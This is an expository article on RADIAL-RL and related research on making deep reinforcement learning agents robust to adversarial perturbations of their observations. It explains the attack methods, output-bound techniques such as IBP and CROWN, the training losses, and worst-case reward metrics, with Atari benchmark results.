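# RADIAL-RL and the robust reinforcement learning research of Lily Weng's lab

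## Why do small changes to an agent's observations matter, and how can their effect be bounded?

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, introduces RADIAL-RL, a method for training game-playing and robot-control agents that still act well when an adversary slightly alters what they observe. In the paper's baseline measurements, a standard agent, with no training against attacks, wins the Atari game Pong 21 to 0. The same agent loses 0 to 21 when an adversary may brighten or darken each pixel by one brightness level, or 1/255 of the full range.

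Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the *agent*, the system that acts, receives an observation, takes an action and collects a *reward*, a number such as +1 for a point won or −1 for a point lost. Its *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and in deep reinforcement learning that rule is a neural network. In the Pong experiment, the network's input was an 84 × 84 greyscale crop of the screen, represented as 7,056 numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent picked a new action every four frames. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over the whole game. Later rewards usually count for slightly less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, often 0.99, once for every step of delay.

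The RADIAL-RL experiments use three standard training algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) learns *Q-values*, written Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) learns action probabilities directly and raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the network predicted. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also learns action probabilities but limits how much each update can change them. It works for continuous actions too, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

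The agent that collapsed at Pong was a DQN agent. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) had already found that every training algorithm they tested on four Atari games was vulnerable, though A3C seemed more resistant than DQN. In the 2021 results, A3C was also more resistant. An ordinary A3C agent still won Pong 21 to 0 at 1/255 and collapsed only at 5/255, which Oikarinen and colleagues attributed to a slightly different network design and the greater randomness of A3C training.

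### A false observation of a true state

RADIAL-RL works in a setting that Zhang, Chen and colleagues formally defined in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). When the environment is in state s, an adversary shows the agent a different state, ν(s). The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. They give the example of a car with an inaccurate GPS reading that turns left, which would be correct at the location its sensors report, and hits a wall at its actual location.

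This *observation perturbation* changes only what the agent sees, so the adversary cannot move the ball or change the score. Other work on robust reinforcement learning varies the environment instead, for example a robot's mass or the friction under it. An adversary who could replace the whole screen would make the problem trivial, so the size of the changes is limited. In the Atari tests, no pixel may differ from its true value by more than the *perturbation size* ε. This limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any one input. Some methods instead limit the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. Within the limit, the adversary may perturb every observation in the game, and it knows the network's weights.

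An agent's action affects what happens next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. If a Pong paddle moves the wrong way for a few steps, it may be too far from the ball to reach it, even if every later observation is clean. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that changing a single early action can send the agent down an entirely different course. Counting changed actions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring lost reward.

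Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

$$\max_{s}\left\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\right\}\;\le\;2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\cdot\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

The left side is the largest drop in expected reward that an adversary can cause for policy π. On the right, R_max is the largest single reward in absolute value, B(s) is the set of allowed perturbed observations, and D_TV is the total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the perturbation, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. The factor multiplying this distance grows very fast with the length of the horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is about 19,800 times R_max, although a discounted total can never exceed 100 times R_max. For a DQN agent, the distance is always 0 or 1 because the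 action either changes or stays the same, so the theorem guarantees something only if no allowed perturbation changes any action in any state. The theorem is a good reason to train for stable actions, but its bound is too loose to predict the score.

In a three-state example by the same authors, the policy that performs best without an attack earns nothing under attack, while a random policy still collects some reward. They also proved that under the strongest adversary there may be no policy that is best in every state. Robustness can therefore conflict with ordinary performance, and the methods below all have to balance the two.

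### Why surviving an attack proves little

The usual way to test a network is to attack it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. As *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) sets it out, each step computes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^t} J\right)$$

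Here J is a loss that increases as the network's output moves away from its original output, which for an agent is the action it would have taken on the true observation. The attack uses the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises J, then moves the pixel a small distance α in that direction. The projection Π then clips any change larger than ε, so every pixel stays within ε of its true value. After several steps, the result is often an image that looks unchanged but triggers a different action. The Atari tests in the 2021 paper ran ten such steps on every frame.

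An attack can prove that an agent is fragile but not that it is robust, because a different search or starting point might have succeeded. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a small network that reads handwritten digits. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to make the network misread an "eight". Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network read it as a "two".

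Defences have a poor record for the same reason. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them against attacks designed for each defence. Some earlier defences had only made the gradient uninformative, which defeats PGD without making the network more stable. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

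Ordinary PGD has a further weakness when applied to agents. It searches for *any* change of action, even one that doesn't reduce the reward. Oikarinen and colleagues saw the reward increase under attack in some of their tests.

### Bounds that hold for every perturbation

The alternative is to compute *output bounds*, a lower and an upper limit that the network's output provably stays within for any perturbation up to size ε. Suppose the bounds place one action's Q-value between 0.6 and 0.9, and every other action's below 0.5. Then no perturbation up to that size can change the agent's choice, even one found by a future attack. If the ranges overlap, the action might change, or the bounds might simply be too wide to rule that out.

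Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the least computationally demanding way to get such bounds. It replaces each input and neuron output with an interval and computes the intervals layer by layer. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The true inputs are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and ε = 0.1.

- The first input may lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and the second anywhere in [0.1, 0.3].
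- With the true inputs, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4.
- The perturbation can move it by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5 in either direction, so the interval before the ReLU is [−0.1, 0.9].
- The ReLU cuts off the negative part, which leaves [0, 0.9].

The same rule applies to a whole layer with weights W and biases b. The interval centres μ pass through the layer as ordinary inputs would, giving μ′ = Wμ + b, and the half-widths r are multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, giving r′ = |W|r.

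The interval is exact for this one neuron, but intervals in later layers can be too wide because IBP ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose a second neuron computes the same function, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. IBP uses only the range of each input, [0, 0.9], so it allows for the first being 0.9 while the second is 0, and returns [−0.9, 0.9]. Many neurons in real networks partly depend on each other in this way, and each further layer takes the inflated intervals as its input. With enough layers, the bounds can become too wide to rule anything out.

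In a deep network with ordinary training, the intervals are often too loose to be useful. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by putting the bounds into the training loss and raising ε slowly from zero, so that the network adapts until its intervals are tight. In one of their digit-reading networks trained this way, IBP alone could guarantee an error rate of at most 8.21% at ε = 0.3. A far slower exact solver lowered that bound only to 8.05%. IBP is also fast, taking about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. For a small digit network, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with training on PGD attacks. RADIAL-RL exploits this property when it puts output bounds into the loss of a reinforcement learning agent.

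### From classifiers to control

Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng worked on output bounds for image classifiers before turning to agents. Exact bounds are impractical to compute for networks of useful size, since verifying a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, and one exact solver could need hours for a network of 300 neurons. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which computes guaranteed but approximate bounds. Where a ReLU might be either on or off, Fast-Lin encloses it between two parallel straight lines. For the neuron above, with y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ running from −0.1 to 0.9, the output lies between 0.9y and 0.9y + 0.09. Because both lines are functions of the inputs, the twin neurons largely cancel when the third neuron subtracts them, and the interval shrinks from ±0.9 to ±0.09. On small networks, Fast-Lin's guaranteed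 safe distance was within a factor of two to three of the exact one, and the computation ran more than 10,000 times faster.

Later that year, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) generalised the idea in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, which introduced a method called CROWN. CROWN lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes, which improved the guaranteed distances by up to 26%. It also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, and it could process a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

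Both methods apply to a single input. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) studies perturbations that never stop, in a system where the network's output affects its next input. Its test case was a cart that must keep a pole balanced while an adversary falsifies the reading of the pole's angle at every step. The method looks for limits on the readings that meet two conditions. As long as the readings stay within the limits, the network's commands must stay within computed bounds, and commands within those bounds must keep the readings within the limits. If the method finds such limits, the readings and commands are guaranteed to stay within them forever. It covered perturbations up to 5.3 times larger than an older method could handle using only how steeply the network's output can change.

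The cart-pole study also shows that random testing can badly underestimate the effect of errors in a feedback loop. With reading errors of up to about 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random error never tilted the pole by more than about 0.07 degrees. A designed sequence of errors of the same size tilted it by about 0.44 degrees, six times as far, because the errors were timed to match the system's resonance. The proof needs a linear model of the physical system and a limit on that model's error, and nobody has such a model for an Atari game. RADIAL-RL bounds only the network's output at each step, so the effect on the whole game has to be tested separately.

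Weng and Luca Daniel of MIT co-wrote all three papers. Tuomas Oikarinen, Wang Zhang and Alexandre Megretski joined them on the RADIAL-RL paper, a collaboration between MIT and UC San Diego, where Weng's lab is based. The team posted a first version in August 2020 and an expanded one in November 2021.

### The two methods to beat

Two robust versions of DQN already existed. One was RS-DQN, which Fischer, Stalder and colleagues proposed in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It splits the agent into two networks. One learns Q-values in the ordinary way, and the other, the student, learns to pick the same actions and plays the game. Only the student receives robust training, because training the Q-network on attacked observations badly damages its play. The student can train on PGD attacks or on interval bounds. In Pong, the PGD-trained student averaged 19.73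 points without an attack and 18.13 under one. Later papers quote these figures, though the attack used four steps and was weaker than the ten-step attacks that became usual. The student trained on interval bounds had provably stable actions for changes of about one brightness level, but averaged only 5.13 points.

SA-DQN, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, does without the student. Huan Zhang, its joint first author, had also been joint first author of Fast-Lin and CROWN. It adds a penalty to the ordinary DQN loss:

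$$\sum_{s}\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\;Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*),\;-c\right\}$$

Here a* is the action the agent prefers on the true observation. The penalty measures how close any other action can come to overtaking a* under the worst allowed perturbation, and it stops falling once a* leads by a small margin c. A companion method, SA-PPO, penalises changes in a PPO agent's actions in a similar way. Finding the worst perturbation exactly takes too much computation, so training either searches for it with PGD or uses a computed bound instead. Both versions scored a perfect 21 at Pong under a ten-step attack at 1/255. All the actions of the version trained on bounds could be proved to stay the same, which for Pong amounts to a guarantee on the score, but this could not be proved for any action of the version trained with PGD.

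## How does RADIAL-RL train agents to resist altered observations?

RADIAL-RL, short for Robust ADversarIAl Loss, keeps an agent's ordinary training algorithm and changes only the loss that training minimises. For each observation in a training batch, it computes output bounds for all perturbations up to size ε and adds a term that depends on them:

$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

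L_nom is the ordinary loss of DQN, A3C or PPO, and L_adv is the adversarial loss, which is large when a perturbation could do harm. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. At κ = 1 the agent trains in the standard way. Lower values put more weight on stability but often reduce the *nominal reward*, which is the reward an agent earns when nobody perturbs its observations.

A loss based on bounds lets the agent keep learning from true observations. Attacking the agent while it learns is a more obvious approach, but it damages the agent's play, which is why RS-DQN kept its Q-network out of robust training. Zhang and colleagues tried such attacks with PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent attacked during half of its training steps later earned a reward of 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent. A DQN agent trained this way at Pong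 averaged only 10.1 points without an attack and still lost 0 to 21 under one.

Oikarinen and colleagues give two ways to construct L_adv. The first replaces the standard loss with an upper bound on its value under any allowed perturbation. In DQN, the standard loss is the squared difference between a Q-value and a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the target is 4.1 and the Q-value is 4, with output bounds of 3.2 and 4.8. The standard loss is 0.1² = 0.01, but a perturbation might raise it to 0.9² = 0.81. Training on this upper bound pulls both ends of the interval towards the target.

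The other way is to penalise overlap between the output bounds of actions that differ in value. This worked better for DQN and A3C in the paper's experiments, so RADIAL-DQN and RADIAL-A3C use it. RADIAL-PPO uses the upper bound on the loss.

### The overlap loss for DQN

An agent's choice is safe if the lower bound on its chosen action's Q-value is above the upper bound of every other action. RADIAL-DQN penalises departures from this condition, but weights them by how much worse the other action is:

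$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y}Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot\max\left(0,\;\overline{Q}(s,y,\epsilon)-\underline{Q}(s,a,\epsilon)+0.5\,Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\right)\right]$$

Here a is the action taken and y stands for each alternative action. The bars above and below Q mark the upper and lower output bounds. Q_diff(s, y) is the amount by which a's Q-value exceeds y's on the true observation, or zero if y is at least as good. The last term is a safety margin of half that difference.

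Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 4 and a lower bound of 3.2, and there are two alternatives.

- The first has a Q-value of 2 and an upper bound of 2.9. Q_diff is 2 and the margin is 1, so the overlap term is 2.9 − 3.2 + 1 = 0.7. It adds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to the loss.
- The second has a Q-value of 3.9 and an upper bound of 4.6. Q_diff is 0.1 and the margin is 0.05, so the overlap term is 4.6 − 3.2 + 0.05 = 1.45. It adds only 0.1 × 1.45 = 0.145.

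No allowed perturbation can make the agent switch to the first alternative, since 2.9 is below 3.2. The first alternative still adds almost ten times as much to the loss as the second, which might overtake the chosen action, because switching to the first would lose more reward. The network estimates that a switch to the first would lose 2 of future reward, while a switch to the second would lose only 0.1. Ruling out the switch to the second would mean narrowing the bounds of two nearly equal actions to fit within a gap of 0.1, which would severely restrict the network for very little benefit.

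This reasoning is limited because a Q-value estimates what follows if the agent plays normally after the current action, whereas an adversary may perturb every observation in the game. Many switches that each lower the expected return by 0.1 could add up, but the loss is calculated separately for each observation.

A perturbation could lower the chosen action's Q-value by up to 0.8, from 4 to 3.2, and raise the first alternative's by up to 0.9, from 2 to 2.9, for a total of 1.7. Because of the margin, the penalty is zero only if this total is at most half the gap between the two unperturbed Q-values, or 1 in this case. The excess of 0.7 is the overlap term. At ε = 0 the Q-values cannot change, so the penalty is zero and only the standard loss remains.

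RADIAL-DQN treats Q_diff as a constant during each update so that training can't reduce the penalty by giving all actions similar Q-values instead of separating their bounds. The Atari agents use a common variant called dueling DQN, whose network outputs one value for the state and a separate "advantage" for each action, then adds them to get the Q-values. The state's value is the same for every action and can't change their order, so RADIAL-DQN computes bounds only for the advantages.

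SA-DQN handles near-equal actions differently because its penalty depends only on the closest rival action and its margin c is fixed. Zhang and colleagues describe c only as a small positive constant, while Oikarinen and colleagues give its value as 1. In the example above, the near-equal action would determine the whole penalty. With c = 1, training would keep pushing the Q-values of 4 and 3.9 apart until they differed by 1, even at ε = 0.

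A gap of 1 is large in these games because SA-DQN's training clips every reward to between −1 and +1. In Pong, it means that taking the second-best action loses a whole point, although a paddle that waits one step can often still reach the ball. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the fixed margin biases SA-DQN's Q-values. RADIAL-DQN's penalty can also push Q-values apart when the bounds are wide, but its margin shrinks with the real difference between the actions.

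### Adapting the loss to A3C

A3C learns action probabilities, so it has no Q-values to compare. Its policy network gives each action a raw score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. RADIAL-A3C measures overlap between the bounds on the raw scores and weights it by the difference in probability:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot\max\left(0,\;\overline{z}(s,y,\epsilon)-\underline{z}(s,a,\epsilon)+0.5\,z_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\right)\right]$$

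For example, if two actions score 2 and 0, the margin is 1, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, so π_diff is about 0.76. If the first score could fall to 1.4 and the second could rise to 0.7, the overlap term is 0.3 and the penalty is about 0.23.

The weight measures harm less directly in A3C than in DQN. A difference in Q-values estimates lost reward, while a difference in probability shows only how strongly the policy prefers one action over another. A3C can strongly prefer one of two actions that lead to much the same result, and RADIAL-A3C would then penalise a harmless overlap.

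A3C's loss has two further parts, an estimate of the state's value and a bonus for keeping actions varied. Neither is used to choose actions after training, so RADIAL-A3C computes both from the true observation.

### Continuous actions and PPO

The overlap loss requires a list of separate actions, each with its own output. A robot controller instead chooses from infinitely many possible forces. Its network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each joint, and the agent draws the force to apply from that curve. Since there are no individual action scores whose bounds could overlap, RADIAL-PPO uses an upper bound on the standard loss.

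PPO's standard loss compares how likely an action is under the current policy and under the older policy that collected the data. It multiplies this ratio by the action's *advantage* A_t, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. Minimising the loss makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. RADIAL-PPO replaces the current probability with a worst-case value π̂:

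$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\min\left(\hat\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\hat\rho_t,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A_t\right)\right],\qquad \hat\rho_t=\frac{\hat\pi(a_t|s_t,\epsilon)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

π̂ is the lowest probability the output bounds allow for a good action and the highest for a bad one. Either choice makes the loss as large as the bounds permit, so no allowed perturbation can raise the true loss above L_adv. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − η and 1 + η, as in ordinary PPO.

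Suppose the network's bell curve for a single joint is centred on a force of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the agent happens to apply 0.5. Perturbations could move the centre anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7.

- With the true observation, the curve's height at 0.5 is 88% of its peak.
- If 0.5 was a good action, RADIAL-PPO moves the centre as far away as the bounds allow, to 0.1. The height at 0.5 falls to 14% of the peak.
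- If 0.5 was a bad action, RADIAL-PPO moves the centre as close as possible. Here 0.5 lies inside the interval, so the height is 100%.

Training can reduce the first kind of loss by narrowing the interval around good actions, and the second by moving the whole interval away from bad ones. Only the current policy needs bounds, because the older policy chose its actions using unperturbed observations.

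The same loss also works when a PPO agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. To find an upper limit on an action's probability, RADIAL-RL sets that action's raw score to its upper bound and all the other scores to their lower bounds. A single perturbation may not be able to produce all these extremes at once, so this method can overestimate the harm a perturbation could do, but it never underestimates it.

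### Standard training first, then robust training

For the Atari games, Oikarinen and colleagues first trained an ordinary DQN agent for 6 million steps. They then trained it with the RADIAL loss for another 4.5 million steps while raising ε from 0 to 1/255. The overlap loss is zero at ε = 0, so the second phase begins as ordinary DQN training, and the network can tighten its initially loose bounds as the penalty grows.

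SA-DQN's training schedule is similar but shorter. Zhang and colleagues trained for 1.5 million steps without the penalty, raised ε over the next 4 million, and finished with half a million steps with ε at its maximum. A RADIAL-DQN agent trains for 10.5 million steps in total, compared with 6 million for SA-DQN, which could account for part of any difference in their scores.

Starting with a competent agent also reduces a risk that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. The overlap loss protects the action that the network currently rates highest. If that rating is wrong, the penalty lowers the better action's upper bound and makes the mistake harder to correct. Such mistakes should be less common after 6 million ordinary steps than at the start, but some will remain. Li and colleagues' competing method,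 CAR-DQN, builds its loss from the largest error a perturbation could cause in a Q-value, so it doesn't depend on the current choice being right.

### How sensitive is the method to its settings?

The size of the margin matters a great deal. Oikarinen and colleagues varied the margin's coefficient, normally 0.5, on the Atari game RoadRunner. Li and colleagues later repeated the test and also attacked the resulting agents with PGD.

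| Margin coefficient | Nominal reward, 2021 test | Nominal reward, 2024 test | Under PGD at 1/255, 2024 test | Under PGD at 5/255, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20,385 | 14,678 | 14,836 | 13,512 |
| 0.5 | 44,495 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 23,248 |
| 0.75 | 4,870 | 3,992 | 3,992 | 3,992 |

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse at 0.75 to an overly strict constraint, which leaves the agent with a simple, low-scoring policy. Their figures fit this explanation. The agent's average score was exactly the same with and without an attack, which is consistent with an agent that hardly reacts to the screen.

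The result at 0.25 is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that a smaller margin may make an agent much less robust, yet their agent trained at 0.25 lost only 8% of its reward at 5/255, while the one trained at 0.5 lost half. The 0.25 agent's ordinary play suffered instead, even though a looser constraint should have made that easier to preserve. Two teams found this pattern, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. Neither result shows that 0.5 is the best setting for other games, and anyone who applies RADIAL-DQN to a new task will probably need to tune the margin.

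The choice of bounds made less difference. Zhang and colleagues had avoided plain IBP for SA-DQN because other researchers had found that its loose bounds could make training unstable and hard to reproduce. They used CROWN-IBP instead, which combines IBP with a backward pass through the network like the one in CROWN. This gives much tighter bounds but takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass. Oikarinen and colleagues tried CROWN-IBP in RADIAL-RL and found no consistent gain, so the extra computation was not worthwhile. Other methods of computing bounds would also work in the loss, as long as they are differentiable.

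Loose bounds may also have helped RADIAL-DQN withstand perturbations larger than those used in training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, an extended version of the 2024 paper. They argue that wide intervals exaggerate the overlap and so act as a stricter constraint, as the margin does. Their RoadRunner agent trained at 1/255 still scored 42,162 under PGD at 3/255, though only 23,248 at 5/255.

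Training with a larger ε extends this range but lowers nominal reward. When Li and colleagues trained RADIAL-DQN at 5/255, its nominal reward fell from 46,224 to 35,160, and it earned 34,826 under an attack of that size. Some of that loss seems to come from RADIAL's method rather than from robustness itself, because CAR-DQN, trained at the same ε, had a nominal reward of 42,545 and earned 39,235 under the attack. The comparison comes from CAR-DQN's inventors and covers one game.

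### Why the authors avoid the term "certified defense"

Researchers often call training with output bounds a "certified defense". Oikarinen and colleagues consider the label misleading because such training "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". A certificate is a proof about one observation, for example that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel can alter the agent's action on a given frame of Pong. Training with the RADIAL loss makes such proofs more likely to succeed, but doesn't guarantee them for new frames. The bounds have to be computed again for each one, and the proof fails if the ranges overlap.

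Image classifiers have the same limitation. Their "verified" error rates apply only to a specific set of test images. The problem is greater for agents because their actions influence what they observe next. The proof that guaranteed SA-DQN's score at Pong covered only the games tested, and Zhang and colleagues pointed out that there are too many other starting conditions to check one by one.

With continuous actions, even a successful proof guarantees less, because a perturbation can almost always change the action somewhat. The proof can only limit the size of that change, such as how much the force on a robot's joint varies. Turning that limit into a guarantee about reward would require knowing how the robot and its surroundings respond to every force in the range. Zhang and colleagues considered this infeasible for all but the simplest environments, such as a pole balanced on a cart.

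## How is worst-case reward estimated, and how did RADIAL agents score in 2021?

A proof about one observation says little about the reward over a whole game. The number that matters there is the *worst-case reward*, the expected total when an adversary chooses the most damaging allowed perturbation at every step:

$$R_{wc}=\min_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

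Here δ_t is the perturbation at step t and r_t is the reward at that step.

In principle there is an exact way to find the worst case. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the value of each state under the strongest adversary satisfies a recursive equation:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a,\,s'}\left[\,r+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\;\middle|\;s,\hat s\,\right]$$

Here r is the reward for the current step, and the expectation averages over the action a that the agent takes after seeing ŝ and the state s′ that follows. The adversary picks the allowed observation ŝ that gives the lowest expected result, assuming it will do the same from the next state on. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess leads to the exact answer.

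This works with three states, but Pong has far too many possible screens. Even for a single screen, finding the worst perturbation of its 7,056 pixels is NP-hard. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the length of the game.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed an estimate that needs only one pass through the game. *Greedy Worst-Case Reward* (GWC) repeats the same procedure at every step:

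1. Compute each action's Q-value on the true observation, along with its output bounds for perturbations up to ε.
2. Find the highest lower bound, and rule out every action whose upper bound falls below it.
3. Take the remaining action with the lowest Q-value, add the reward to the total and move to the next state.

Suppose an agent has three actions to choose from.

| Action | Q-value | Output bounds |
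|---|---|---|
| Up | 5.0 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| Stay | 4.0 | 3.1 to 4.6 |
| Down | 1.0 | 0.3 to 2.0 |

Up has the highest lower bound, 4.2. Down's upper bound is below that, so no allowed perturbation can make the agent choose Down. Stay's upper bound is 4.6, so a perturbation might make the agent choose Stay over Up. GWC therefore selects Stay, the lower-valued of the two remaining actions.

For an A3C agent, GWC uses action probabilities instead of Q-values. GWC does not search for perturbations, so a failed search cannot inflate the agent's score. However, it needs a separate output for each action, so it cannot evaluate robot controllers whose actions are continuous forces.

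### What the greedy choice can miss

Because Q-values assume normal play afterwards, the lowest-valued action doesn't always lead to the worst outcome under a continuing attack. Suppose the game above lasts for one more decision, and the bounds leave these possibilities:

- After Stay, only one action is possible, and the total reward is 4.
- After Up, two actions are possible. The better one gives a total of 5 and the other gives 0.

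GWC takes Stay and gives a worst-case reward estimate of 4. An adversary could reduce the reward further by leaving the first observation unchanged, so that the agent goes Up, and then perturbing the second observation.

*Absolute Worst-Case Reward* (AWC) detects this case because it tries every sequence of actions that the bounds allow and reports the lowest total, here 0. But if two actions remained possible at each of 80 steps, AWC would have to try about 10²⁴ sequences, whereas GWC would still play the game only once.

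When the policy and environment are deterministic, AWC is never higher than GWC or the true worst case, because it covers every action sequence that could produce either one. GWC can be above or below the true worst case. In the example, if some perturbation can trigger the bad action after Up, the true worst case is 0, so GWC's 4 is too high. If the ranges overlap only because the bounds are loose, and no perturbation changes either decision, the true worst case is 5, so 4 is too low. When chance affects the game, AWC is no longer a guaranteed lower limit, because it records only one outcome of each action, which may be lucky.

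Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with AWC on Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. To limit the computation AWC required, they checked only whether a RADIAL-DQN agent was certain to score its first point within 80 steps. GWC matched AWC in every episode at 1, 1.2 and 1.5 times the training ε of 1/255. At 1.3 and 1.4 times, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and overestimated the worst-case result in the other three.

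This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because it covers one agent and the opening of one game, with a result that could only be 0 or 1. Over a full game, a greedy choice has many more chances to miss a worse path. The test also compared GWC only with AWC, which depends on the same bounds, so it could not show how far loose bounds pushed both below the true worst case.

### Why provably stable actions are not enough

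The *action certification rate* (ACR), which Zhang and colleagues used to evaluate SA-DQN, is the share of steps at which the output bounds prove that no allowed perturbation changes the action. A high rate can be falsely reassuring because ACR gives a harmless change of action the same weight as a disastrous one.

On Pong, SA-DQN has a perfect ACR of 1.000 and RADIAL-DQN has 0.894. Under a PGD attack at 5/255, SA-DQN averages −19.75 points, while RADIAL-DQN wins 21 to 0. RADIAL-A3C has a lower ACR of 0.755 and also wins 21 to 0. Its GWC is also 21, so it would win every point even if it took the lowest-valued possible action at each step.

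The Pong comparison is flawed, though, because Oikarinen and colleagues computed ACR at 1/255, where SA-DQN also scores 21 under attack. Its perfect rate was therefore accurate at that size. GWC at 1/255 doesn't predict the collapse either, since it is 21 for both DQN agents. The example does show that an unproven action often doesn't lower the reward, and that a guarantee at one perturbation size is little evidence of robustness at a larger one.

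The comparison is cleaner on Freeway, where the measures use the same ε. SA-DQN has a slightly higher ACR than RADIAL-DQN (1.000 versus 0.998) but a lower GWC score (30.0 versus 33.25), so its actions are stable but slightly worse than RADIAL-DQN's. A more extreme example was a DQN agent trained with RADIAL's other loss, the upper bound on the standard loss. It had an ACR of 1.000 but scored only 21.75 at every attack size, while an ordinary agent scored 33.9 without an attack.

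### Atari: the gap opens beyond the training ε

The Atari tests used the same four games as earlier papers on robust DQN. Each score is an average over 20 runs, and all the robust agents were trained at ε = 1/255. The differences between methods were clearest in RoadRunner, a game in which a bird collects seed along a road while a coyote chases it.

| Agent | Nominal | PGD 1/255 | PGD 3/255 | PGD 5/255 | GWC 1/255 | ACR 1/255 |
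|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 | 0 | 0.000 |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 | 0.602 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 0.994 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 | 31,885 | 0.923 |

Without an attack, SA-DQN scored slightly higher than RADIAL-DQN, by about one standard error. At 1/255, the perturbation size both had trained for, their scores were nearly the same. RADIAL-DQN did better only against larger perturbations, keeping 89% of its nominal reward at 3/255 and 54% at 5/255, compared with 44% and 7% for SA-DQN. RS-DQN scored much lower, with 12,107 without an attack and 5,753 under one.

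A high GWC is good evidence of robustness, but a low GWC can result from either a weak agent or loose bounds. SA-DQN, for example, scored 44,300 under PGD at 1/255 but had a GWC of 0. PGD may have missed a ruinous series of perturbations, or the bounds on SA-DQN's network may be too loose to rule out actions that no perturbation could trigger. It isn't clear from these scores which explanation is right. Ordinary A3C had a similar gap on Pong, with a score of 21 under PGD and a GWC of −21. RADIAL training tightens the bounds used to calculate GWC, so the measure favours agents trained this way.

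RADIAL-DQN's advantage over SA-DQN was smaller on two other games. On BankHeist at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN averaged 1,182.5 and SA-DQN averaged 1,130, but the standard errors were 43.3 and 29.1, so 20 runs aren't enough to establish a real difference. On Freeway at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 29.1 and SA-DQN scored 27.65.

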